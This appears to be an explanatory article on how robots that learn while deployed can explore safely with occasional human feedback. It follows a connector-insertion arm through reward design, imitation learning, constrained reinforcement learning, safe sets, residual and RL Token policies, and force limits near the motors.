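# Safe exploration and occasional human feedback for robots that learn while deployed

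## What it means for a robot to learn on the job, and how that differs from programming it

A robot that learns on the job keeps changing its behaviour after it starts work. It attempts a task and records what happened, and an algorithm uses the record to adjust the function that turns its sensor readings into movements. People occasionally help by showing the robot the task, taking over when an attempt goes wrong, judging the result, or putting the parts back for another try. The methods come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, and from imitation learning, in which it copies recorded human actions.

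Learning on the job requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results the robot cannot yet predict. On real machinery, some of those actions can break a part or injure someone. Safe exploration keeps the harm within a stated limit during learning as well as afterward. Learning also depends on feedback from people, which is scarce because those who could give it usually have their own work to do.

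One example is a robot arm that plugs a connector into a circuit board while a person works beside it. It makes 10 decisions a second and has 30 seconds per attempt, or 300 decisions. At the start, it succeeds 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but real systems come close to them.

### The arm as an engineer would program it

The board sits in a fixture at a measured position, the gripper holds the connector at a measured angle, and the program is a fixed sequence of moves between known points. The last few millimetres need more care, because no measurement is exact. Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, hired two robot vendors to solve connector insertions from a benchmark of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The vendors' routine is typical. The arm moves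 to a preset pose just short of contact and advances until the force reading passes a threshold. It then holds the pressure constant and slides the plug across the board in a spiral. When the plug moves inwards by more than a set distance, the program treats it as inserted and stops the search.

The engineer adds a rule to this routine for each fault they foresee. If the arm meets nothing where the board should be, it stops and calls someone. If the arm finishes the spiral without finding a hole, it backs off and tries once more.

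### The arm as a learner

The learning arm chooses its own movements instead of following a path someone wrote for it. At each of its 300 decisions, it receives a state $s$, which describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and chooses an action $a$. It chooses using a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In *WireCraft* (2026), a simulation benchmark for industrial cable and connector handling, the state for an insertion is a list of 42 numbers, including the joint positions and the exact location of the plug and socket. The action is a small movement of the gripper, with three directions of travel and three of rotation, plus a command to open or close it.

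A physical arm works from what it can sense rather than from such a list. In *SHaRe-RL*, the closest real counterpart to the running example, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance, also at 10 decisions a second. Their policy receives a small image from a camera on the wrist and the two latest readings of the arm's pose, velocity and contact forces. The symbol $s$ commonly stands for such readings too.

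After each action the arm receives a reward $r$, a number that records how well the task is going. (Harm gets a number of its own, the cost, so that a quick insertion cannot pay for a bruised hand.) A sparse reward is 1 when the plug is seated and 0 otherwise. A shaped reward also pays for progress along the way. The learner tries to make the discounted return large:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

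The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Its exact value matters in a long task. A reward of 1 at the last of 300 decisions is worth about 0.05 at the first decision if $\gamma = 0.99$, but 0.74 if $\gamma = 0.999$.

A sparse reward arrives long after the actions that earned it, and the learner has to work out which ones those were. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a robotics company's account of its own system, gives the case of a robot that cannot fit the filter holder into an espresso machine. The error lay in the grasp, some time before, and not in the insertion that failed. Learning algorithms deal with this through a critic, a learned estimate of how much future reward follows from a state or an action. The literature also calls it a value function, and it has two common forms:

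$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the arm follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the arm first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The difference $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage. It is positive when the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state, so training can make such actions more likely without waiting for the attempt to end.

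The critic's output is easy to interpret with the reward used in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), which is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one. On successful attempts, the critic predicts the number of steps remaining, written as a negative number. If the prediction for the connector arm goes from −80 to −120 after one movement, that movement set the arm back by 40 steps, or about four seconds.

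To train the critic, the algorithm compares its estimate with a slightly better-informed one. Luo and colleagues minimise the squared difference

$$\big(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\,]\big)^2$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed. The bracket contains one reward that the robot really received, plus the critic's estimate from the next state onwards. Nothing in the formula requires the current policy to have chosen $a$. A person may have chosen it, or last week's version of the policy, because the formula asks the current policy only for the next action, $\pi(s')$. Learning from data that another policy produced goes by the name of off-policy learning, and on a robot it saves a great deal of time, since every past attempt stays useful. Luo and colleagues never delete anything from their store of past experience, the replay buffer. Stranghöner and colleagues compared an off-policy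 learner with one that could use only fresh data, both without human help. After three hours the off-policy learner succeeded in 35% of test attempts and the other in 5%, no better than a policy acting at random.

Exploration usually comes from randomness. The policy samples its action from a distribution, or the algorithm adds noise to it. Luo and colleagues found that in insertion tasks, random jitter lowers the chance of getting a plug through a narrow opening. They removed the noise and relied on human demonstrations and the irregularities of training to supply variety.

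### What changes when learning replaces programming

Programming a robot means specifying its movements, whereas setting one up to learn means specifying what counts as success and leaving the movements to training. This changes the work but does not always reduce it. The shaped reward in *WireCraft* has separate weights for reaching, grasping, carrying, alignment, insertion depth and final seating, and somebody had to choose each of them, from 10 up to 6,000. A sparse reward avoids that labour, but the robot learns slowly from it, so people add demonstrations. Learning still took less work in the study by Luo and colleagues. The vendors retuned their parameters for every type of connector, while the learning system needed a new target position and a few new demonstrations.

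A program has no rule for unforeseen events, so at best it stops when one happens. *Graph-Based Adaptive Planning for Coordinated Dual-Arm Robotic Disassembly of Electronic Devices (eGRAP)* (2026) describes robot cells with fixed programs that work well in tightly controlled conditions but struggle when parts vary, fasteners are missing or components are damaged. A learned policy always produces some action, which may be a good one, but it won't necessarily stop when a situation is beyond what it has learned. Luo and colleagues had a person move the board by hand during the insertion, which had never happened in training, and the arm still succeeded in over 95% of 50 trials. But it failed when the board moved faster or further than its training had prepared it for, and the vision model performed poorly when the lighting or background changed.

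To fix an error in a program, an engineer finds the faulty rule, edits it, and can usually tell which cases the edit affects. The learning arm gets new data instead. In one recurring failure, the plug slid down outside the socket wall and the arm kept pushing, because no reward guided it back. A person took control, lifted the plug over the wall and handed control back. Around ten such corrections were enough for the arm to succeed at the task, and no programmer had to describe the fault. But training changes one set of numbers that determines the arm's behaviour in every state, so fixing the failure at the socket wall can spoil an approach that used to work.

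The clearest advantage programming still has over learning is that a program is easier to verify. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), explains that control theory starts from a model of the robot and offers guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts more readily, but with weaker guarantees. An engineer can read every branch of the insertion program and work out the largest force it will command. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the fixture has shifted by three millimetres, the program will still follow its specified motion and attempt the insertion in the wrong place. For a neural network, the evidence is mostly statistical. Luo and colleagues reported 13,069 successes in 13,096 trials, which is impressive for three types of connector under the disturbances they tried.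 That result doesn't guarantee success with a fourth type, and the team wanted far larger tests before claiming the reliability that industry expects.

Engineers can program some parts of a task and let the robot learn the rest. Stranghöner and colleagues scripted the approach, the coarse alignment and the reset, which returns the robot and parts to a state from which the next attempt can start. The robot learned only the insertion, where its policy controlled three of the six directions of motion. The policy set target velocities ten times a second. A conventional control loop running 500 times a second turned these into forces, and programmed limits capped the forces before they reached the motors. With this setup, the arm reached 100% success in three hours. A version that learned the whole insertion in all six directions, with the same kind of human help, reached 65%. The sample is small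 (two training runs, 20 test attempts at the end), and the comparison comes from the group that designed the better-performing system. Still, an advantage for that system is plausible, because the arm doesn't need to experiment in the directions that the engineer fixes.

The programmed part can also restrict the learned part's output. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), a policy sets how stiffly the arm resists being pushed, and a separate layer keeps every stiffness value within a range supplied from outside. Keeping stiffness within that range does not by itself guarantee that the contact force stays within its limit, so the study checks the force at every physics step and counts an insertion that exceeds the limit as a failure.

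### Copying people, and why small errors compound

Most learning arms do not begin from nothing. A person steers the arm through the task a few dozen times, and the algorithm fits a policy to the recorded pairs of state and action, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrator's actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Learning from demonstrations is ordinary supervised learning, the kind used to train a program to label photographs. It needs no reward, critic or exploration. According to Physical Intelligence, demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but very rarely every time.

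The reason is that a robot's mistake changes the state it must act from next, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. If an arm tilts the plug by two degrees, the recordings contain little about what to do, because the demonstrators rarely tilted it. The policy's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong than its last, and another mistake takes the arm even further from the situations in the recordings.

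The running example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that all of the arm's failures come from slips it never recovers from, and that a slip has the same probability $\varepsilon$ at each of the 300 decisions. A success rate of 60% then means $(1-\varepsilon)^{300} = 0.6$, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0017, or one slip in 590 decisions. The policy copies its teacher correctly 99.8% of the time but still fails in two attempts out of five. To succeed in 99% of attempts, it could make only one slip in about 30,000 decisions. When slips are rare, the number of decisions the arm makes after a slip grows roughly as $\varepsilon T^2/2$ for an attempt of $T$ decisions, so a task twice as long has four times as many.

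The calculation is too pessimistic because real arms recover from some slips, but it does suggest where improvement has to come from. Better copying within the demonstrated states helps less and less, whereas data on how to recover from a tilted plug keeps one error from leading to the next. People can provide this data by correcting the robot in the states it actually reaches, which is the idea behind DAgger, a standard imitation learning algorithm. The robot can also collect it through its own trials.

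A second limit of copying is that the robot inherits its teachers' habits, and more data of the same kind does not remove them. In the study by Stranghöner and colleagues, the operators steered with a six-way joystick and tended to align one axis at a time. A policy that only imitated their demonstrations and corrections reached 80% success and took 7.4 seconds per insertion. The version with reinforcement learning took 3.5 seconds, a second faster than a human expert operating the same arm, partly because it had learned to align several axes at once.

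### When the policy changes

"Learning while deployed" covers two arrangements with different consequences for safety. In online learning, the policy changes while the robot is working, and the robot uses the new version in the same session. Stranghöner and colleagues did this with two programs running side by side. One operated the arm and sent its experience to the other, which trained on it and returned new network weights at fixed intervals. The networks were small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

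Round-based learning separates data collection from training. The robots collect a batch of field data with a fixed policy, the developers retrain offline, and then they send out a new checkpoint, a saved version of the policy. Amin and colleagues work this way with their method, RECAP, and list the lack of a fully online loop among its limitations. One practical reason for rounds is the size of the model. Their policy is a pretrained robot model, already trained on many other tasks and robots, and is built on a network of about five billion parameters. One round of retraining took an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end data-centre processor.

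The slower arrangement makes it easier to protect the person beside the arm, because somebody can test the new checkpoint between training and use. Online learning has no such pause unless the designers build one in, so the robot may act on a policy that nobody has examined.

Training in simulation is a third approach, although it uses much the same algorithms. A simulated robot practises in a physics program, where collisions do no damage and thousands of copies can run at once. This works very well for walking, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported in 2026 that practically every maker of humanoid robots teaches gait this way. Handling objects is harder, because simulators model friction and contact imperfectly and a policy can come to depend on those errors. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 varied environments, and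 the resulting policy could put an apple on a plate with a real arm. They did not include insertion, which they described as an open challenge.

Vedder predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will follow language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. If he is right, working robots will need to do less of the trial and error. His forecast is less likely to hold for tasks such as fitting a connector with a clearance of a few tenths of a millimetre. A new batch of boards with slightly tighter sockets would still appear first on the factory floor.

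### A commercial example

Jonathan Scholz and Oleg Sushkov, who co-wrote the 2021 insertion study, now sell learning on the job as a product. They founded Reimagine Robotics with two former colleagues in April 2025 and announced it publicly in August 2026. The company says a worker shows the robot a task, watches it try, and corrects it on the spot, without a specialist programmer (Reimagine Robotics, 2026). It reports that its robots tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business and that a three-robot cell takes apart used hard drives.

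It also says that during the hard-drive project it cut the time to prototype and test a new robot behaviour from about one day to around ten minutes. Trade coverage, such as The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), attributes this claim to the company. The announcement does not state how many behaviours the figure covers, how the company measured it, or how often the behaviours then succeeded, so a behaviour prototyped in ten minutes could still work only 60% of the time. The announcement also does not make clear whether the policy changes during the shift or between shifts.

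A robot taught by demonstration is not necessarily learning on the job. *Back to school* (King, 2026), an article in the European Commission's research magazine, profiles the Czech firm RoboTwin, which records a worker doing the job once and converts the movements into a robot program. The worker does not have to write code, but if the robot then repeats the program unchanged, it is still a programmed robot.

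### Why learning in the field needs both limits and people

An untrained arm that tries random movements near a circuit board will sooner or later press hard in the wrong direction. Stranghöner and colleagues warn that exploration in assembly work easily produces destructive contact forces, and that collisions also harm learning because they end attempts early and leave less to learn from. Brunke and colleagues call for safety during learning as well as in the finished policy. For the connector arm, this means staying inside the safe set, the states from which some available sequence of actions still avoids harm.

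Luo and colleagues took a more relaxed view of safety and left it off their list of criteria, arguing that a suitably compliant controller, which makes the arm yield when something pushes back, can provide it in the last inch of an insertion. That is reasonable for the plug and the socket, but it does not cover a hand that reaches across the arm's path as the arm moves to the board.

People help because success is rare at the start. If an early policy seats the plug once in a thousand 30-second attempts, it receives one reward in more than eight hours, not counting resets. Luo and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations on their connectors, and it solved none of the tasks. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot hand and a hammer. Training with a sparse reward alone failed, training with a shaped reward took 50 hours, and 25 human demonstrations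 cut that to about six.

Help during training adds to what demonstrations provide. A person can take control of the robot during an attempt. Researchers usually call this takeover an intervention, and the person's actions during it the correction. Stranghöner and colleagues measured how much each kind of help contributed within their three hours of training. The full method reached 100% success, compared with 45% without takeovers and 35% without takeovers or demonstrations. With 20 test attempts, chance could easily explain the gap between 45% and 35%, but not the gap between 100% and 45%. Takeovers became shorter as the policy improved, and by the end of training the operators no longer needed them.

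A human supervisor prevents some accidents, but not reliably enough to replace a programmed limit. A robot that makes 10 decisions a second will take five more actions in the half second a supervisor needs to notice trouble and press the stop button.

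## Setting the safety requirement and the starting policy

Before the arm makes its first attempt, someone has to decide which outcomes count as harm, how much of each is acceptable, which policy the arm will start with, and how much of that policy may change during training. These choices matter most early on, when the policy still fails two out of five attempts.

### Listing the harms

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats harm to people, to the robot's surroundings and to the robot itself as safety problems. The connector arm could trap the worker's hand, crack the board, bend a pin or overload its own force sensor.

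Each harm needs a cost that the robot can compute. The robot's sensors do not measure bruises, so the engineer picks something measurable that comes before one, such as speed near a hand or contact force above a threshold. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses two distances from an obstacle. The robot incurs a cost when it comes within the first, and coming within the second, shorter distance counts as a collision and ends the attempt. The robot can therefore learn from near misses as well as from crashes.

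Each type of harm should have its own cost function. If the engineer adds the costs together, a policy can increase the risk to the worker and offset it by reducing wear on the gripper.

### Three forms of limit

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ at each decision and a budget $d$:

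$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big]\le d$$

The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost per attempt within the budget $d$. Single attempts may go far over $d$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and states that it does not guarantee that every attempt stays within the budget.

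Many versions discount the cost as well as the reward. That would be a mistake for the connector arm. The plug meets the board near the end of the attempt, so discounting would shrink the cost of a harmful push.

A chance constraint limits the share of attempts in which any harm occurs:

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{harm at any decision } t)\le \xi$$

The safety requirement permits harm in a fraction $\xi$ of attempts, and an attempt with one harmful decision counts the same as an attempt with a hundred.

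The two limits are related. If each harmful decision has a cost of 1 and nothing is discounted, the probability of any harm in an attempt cannot exceed the expected number of harmful decisions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, and that some researchers use this inequality to replace them with an average budget. A budget of 0.03 ensures harm in at most 3% of attempts, but it is stricter than necessary. For example, a policy that presses too hard for 20 decisions in 1% of attempts has an average cost of 0.2, which exceeds the budget, although the policy would satisfy a 3% chance constraint.

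A per-step constraint applies to every decision:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi_t\quad\text{for every } t,\ \text{with probability } 1$$

This requirement has no exceptions, even after a thousand attempts without a violation. The threshold $\xi_t$ can change during an attempt, so the engineer could allow 5 newtons of contact force on the approach and 40 while the plug goes in (illustrative figures).

Some methods described as per-step only limit an average. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) bounds the expected cost in each state, which is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary budget gives, but a single action can still exceed the limit by chance. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends whole-attempt budgets for quantities such as energy use, and per-step limits for avoiding accidents and damage.

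Safe exploration requires the limit to hold during training too. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, every policy $\pi_n$ that the robot runs while learning must meet the budget, not only the last one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is stricter and requires the constraints to hold with probability 1 even during training. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning offers weaker guarantees than either. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for example, presents an algorithm for hard constraints but explicitly addresses only the safety of the finished policy, not safety during exploration. An engineer who uses such a method for a robot arm beside a person needs another way to protect that person during training.

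### How firm each limit is

Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels, according to how firmly they hold:

- **Level I:** the method encourages the robot to respect the constraint. It may add a penalty for violations or keep the expected total cost under a budget.
- **Level II:** the robot satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability $p$ at each time step.
- **Level III:** the robot satisfies the constraint at every time step, without exception.

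The budget in a constrained Markov decision process, one of the most popular formulations in the field, therefore belongs to the weakest level.

Level II can sound safer than it is, because the probability applies to a single time step. Suppose that each of the arm's decisions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of harm in one attempt is then

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{300}\approx 0.03$$

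so about 30 of every 1,000 attempts cause harm. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 attempts take a little over eight hours. An arm that is 99.99% safe at each decision would hurt someone or break something about 30 times in a shift.

If harmful decisions cluster within attempts, fewer attempts contain them. With ten harmful decisions in each bad attempt, the same rate would affect about three attempts in 1,000 instead of 30. The engineer should not count on this before seeing data, and would do better to start from the harm that is tolerable over the whole training period and work back to an acceptable risk per decision. A 99% chance of completing 1,000 attempts without any harm requires a risk of about 1 in 30 million per decision.

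*SB-TRPO* argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and so sets the budget to zero. Because costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that harm has probability zero. Gu and colleagues warn that a budget of zero can leave the robot performing its task badly. For example, an arm that never touches the board, to avoid cracking it, can't insert a plug.

Both points are right, about different quantities. The engineer can enforce a strict limit on what the controller commands, such as speed, because a program can check every command before it reaches the motors. Whether a board cracks also depends on the board, and a probability is the most that anyone can honestly state for that. Brunke and colleagues observe that practical systems often mix levels in this way. A requirement for the connector arm might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

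| Harm | What the cost records | Form of limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper strikes or traps a hand | A command faster than a crawl while the sensors detect a hand within 30 cm | Per step | None, ever |
| The board cracks or a pin bends | Contact force above 40 newtons | Chance | 1 attempt in 1,000 |
| The gripper pads wear out | Distance slid under load | Average budget | 20 cm per attempt |

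### How an average can hide harm

Suppose the budget allows an average of one decision per attempt above the force limit. One policy exceeds the limit for a single decision, a tenth of a second, in every attempt. A second policy stays within the limit for 99 attempts, then presses on the board above the limit for ten seconds in the hundredth. Both meet the budget with an average of one, but only the second is likely to destroy a board. A chance constraint is worse here because it favors the second policy, which exceeds the limit in 1% of attempts, over the first, which exceeds it in all of them.

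*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* instead constrains the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst attempts. For the worst 1% of attempts, this average is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second, so a limit of 5 would reject only the second.

Harm can also be concentrated in one kind of situation, and conditional value at risk does not reveal that. Suppose the worker reaches across the arm in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the arm strikes the worker's hand in 10 of those. The overall rate of harm is 1%, so the policy satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but the risk is 50% whenever the worker reaches in. The worst 1% of attempts would look the same if the ten strikes had happened in unrelated situations.

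The remedy is to set the limit for the situation itself. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* writes its per-step limit as $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t \mid s_t]\le\epsilon$. Because the expectation is conditioned on the state $s_t$, the limit has to hold when a hand is in the way, however rarely that happens. The engineer still has to anticipate the situation and make sure the robot's sensors can detect it.

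### Keeping a way back

A state can be harmless now and still make harm unavoidable. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a hand 8 cm away. It travels 5 cm before its next decision and needs another 5 cm to stop if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so no command can prevent the collision.

The safe set excludes such states. In symbols, it is

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}=\{\,s_0 : \text{some } a_0,a_1,\dots \text{ keeps } c_t=0 \text{ for all } t\ge 0\,\}$$

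The definition assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. If it isn't, the engineer has to add a probability to the definition. Some authors use "safe set" for all the states that the rules allow, whether or not the robot can stay among them. For a moving machine, the boundaries of the two sets can be a full braking distance apart.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, based their definition of safety on the ability to return. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed ergodicity, which means that the robot can reach any state from any other, so that every mistake is eventually reversible. A helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to its starting point. Demanding a certain return would rule out almost everything, since there is nearly always a small chance of an unlucky sequence that breaks the machine. They therefore required an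 exploration policy $\pi_o$ to leave a way back with at least a chosen probability $\delta$:

$$\text{for some } \pi_r,\quad \Pr\big(\text{reach } s_0 \mid \text{follow } \pi_o \text{ until time } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\big)\ge\delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $T$ is the moment somebody recalls the robot, and $\pi_r$ is a return policy. The probability covers chance events and the robot's uncertainty about how the world works.

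Moldovan and Abbeel gave counterexamples to simpler definitions, and two of them matter for the connector arm. Labelling individual states and actions as safe or unsafe is not enough, because the danger can depend on how often the robot repeats them. A push with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bending a pin may be acceptable once but not 300,000 times. The existence of a way back is also not enough if the robot doesn't know which one to use. For example, a latch might open when pressed on one connector model and when lifted on another, and break under the wrong movement. An arm that cannot tell the models apart cannot rely on either movement, even though each model has a safe release.

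They proved that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Their algorithm instead solves a stricter version that a computer can handle, which also rules out some exploration that would have been safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept the idea of returning but required less computation. Its robot explored outwards from states already known to be safe.

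If the home state includes an intact board, the requirement that the robot be able to return home rules out cracking the board, because the robot could not then return to that state. But an arm can bruise someone's hand and still return home, so temporary harm needs a separate limit.

### Why a competent start is a safety measure

A robot that learns only by trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one, as Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. With a good starting policy, the robot rarely chooses such actions to begin with.

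Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express the value of a safe start mathematically. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit after $t$ updates, with negative values meaning that it is within the limit. Under their method and its assumptions, with high probability,

$$e_t\le w_t\,e_0+(1-w_t)\,m$$

The weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and shrinks with each update, and $m$ is a margin for errors in estimating harm from a limited number of attempts. If the first policy is within the limit, every later policy exceeds the limit by at most $m$. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks gradually, and the robot keeps causing too much harm in the meantime. If each update removed a tenth of the remaining excess, more than a third of the original excess would be left after ten updates.

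The guarantee's formula requires at least 166,000 attempts before each update to estimate the chance of harm to within one percentage point, with an error probability of 1 in 1,000. The connector arm would need 58 days of continuous work to collect them. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, then transferred them to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

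A policy can make its early mistakes in simulation, where they do no physical damage. But one that meets a safety limit there may still exceed it on the real robot, because the real plug and socket may behave differently from the simulated ones.

Demonstrations come from the real arm and the real board. They show actions a person was willing to take, which keeps the robot's first attempts away from most destructive actions. But they can also limit learning. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues warn that a poor baseline policy can severely limit what a method achieves when it explores around that baseline.

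A pretrained robot model has already handled many objects but usually needs more training for a precise task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) started with such a model and trained it on demonstrations, then added human corrections from several robots. The model then learned from its own attempts, with people supplying success labels and resets. On a phone-packaging task, its success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots collecting data. The team measured this over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement was not limited to the robots that collected the data.

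These success rates don't show how the robots failed. Of two policies that each succeed 60% of the time, one may fail by stopping short of the socket and the other by pressing on the board. The first is the better starting point even if it learns more slowly. An engineer can tell them apart by running the candidates at low speed and force, with learning switched off, and recording the costs.

### Deciding which parts of the policy may change

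The most flexible option is to let training change all the weights, the numbers that determine a network's output. RECAP, the method of Amin and colleagues, trains the whole pretrained model. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that RECAP more than doubled the rate of completed work on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. Full retraining can correct mistakes in perception, grasping and insertion, but it can also alter behaviour that was already safe, so the engineer has to test everything again.

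A residual policy keeps the original fixed and adds a learned correction to its output:

$$a=a_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\Delta(s)$$

If the correction $\Delta$ lies between −1 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 2 mm, no command can differ from the original by more than 2 mm in any direction, but small differences can accumulate. Ten corrections in the same direction can move the gripper 2 cm in a second unless the original policy moves it back. When the plug is touching the board, even 2 mm may be enough to crack the board.

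In DSRL, another method, the original model turns noise into actions, and the learner chooses only the noise. The robot can therefore take only actions that the original model could have produced.

### RL Token

Xu and colleagues, at Physical Intelligence, keep a large model frozen and train a small network, or head, on top of it. The large model interprets the camera images and proposes movements, and the small network learns to improve those movements. Their tasks included plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger, so the method is directly relevant to the connector arm.

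They first fine-tune the pretrained model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task. They also train an encoder that compresses the model's internal representation of the scene into one short vector, the RL token. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from this vector, so the encoder learns to keep the information that matters. They then freeze the model and the encoder. The fine-tuned model runs the robot alone for a while to fill the replay buffer with competent attempts that the critic can learn from.

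Then the small network, the actor, takes over the hardest part of the task. The large model proposes a sequence of movements $\tilde a$, and the actor receives the first ten of them together with the RL token and measurements of the arm's own state, such as the gripper's pose in the Ethernet and charger tasks. It outputs its own ten movements $a$, which cover a fifth of a second. Training minimises

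$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the actor's information about the state. The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises distance from the proposal. A larger $\beta$ keeps the actor closer to the original model. Early in training the actor could simply copy the proposal, so the training program replaces the proposal with zeros half the time, which forces the actor to learn to produce movements of its own.

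A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, decides during training when to hand control to the actor, and can take over. When they do, the system records their actions in place of both the actor's movements and the proposal, so the penalty draws the actor towards the correction rather than back to the movement the person rejected.

Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, excluding resets and other overhead. On the hardest part of driving a screw, success rose from 20% to 65%. The large model was already reliable at the Ethernet task, and training made it faster. Half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. It had learned to press and wiggle the plug, which nobody had shown it.

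The most informative results about safety come from versions with parts removed. Removing the penalty ($\beta=0$) reduced performance more than any other change. Without the proposal as an input, the actor eventually did as well on the Ethernet task, but it drifted early on and failed considerably more often during training. Xu and colleagues counted failed attempts rather than harm, so the results support the idea that staying near a competent policy makes exploration safer, but they don't measure safety directly.

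The penalty also lets the actor move any distance from the proposal if the critic predicts enough extra return. With $\beta=1$, the actor gains by moving a squared distance of 0.25 whenever the critic predicts more than 0.25 of extra return. The critic is least reliable for actions the robot has seldom tried, so an overestimate can draw the actor towards them. RL Token has no separate cost or budget, and even a strict bound on the distance would only keep the arm's actions close to those of the original policy, including any dangerous ones. Limiting force or speed requires a safety filter that checks the action itself.

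Restricting what can change also restricts what the robot can learn. On the Ethernet task, DSRL matched RL Token's success rate but gained much less speed, which Xu and colleagues attribute to DSRL staying so close to the original model. PLD, a residual method, failed to learn the task. The researchers attribute this to PLD choosing one movement at a time, which spreads a single reward over hundreds of decisions, so the failure is weak evidence against residual corrections in general. RL Token's wiggling shows that a small network can find new techniques. But the network cannot repair a bad grasp made before it took control, or recover visual details that the frozen model did not capture.

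A small network that acts only during the insertion is a sensible first choice for the connector arm. It leaves the approach past the worker's hands as the engineer tested it, and the engineer can restore the original policy by switching the network off. If most of the remaining failures begin with the grasp, however, the engineer will have to retrain more of the model and repeat the safety tests for the whole movement.

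## Blocking dangerous actions when the hazards are known

When an engineer can name a hazard in advance, the arm doesn't have to learn to avoid it, because programmed controls can block the dangerous action however poor the policy is. The lowest layers limit force, position and speed at all times. A safety filter above them checks each proposed action against the current scene and replaces it if it is unsafe.

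### Limits close to the motors

The connector arm's policy does not command the motors directly. It moves a target position $x^*$, and an impedance controller pulls the gripper towards it as if a spring and a damper joined the two:

$$F=K(x^*-x)-D\dot x$$

Here $x$ is the gripper's position, $K$ the stiffness of the spring and $D$ the damping. Suppose that $K$ is 2,000 newtons per metre and the policy puts the target 10 cm below the surface of the board. The gripper cannot get there, so it presses on the board with 200 newtons. To prevent this, the controller caps the distance between the target and the gripper. With a cap of 2 cm, the steady force cannot exceed 40 newtons, the limit in the arm's safety requirement, wherever the policy puts the target. (All these figures are illustrative.)

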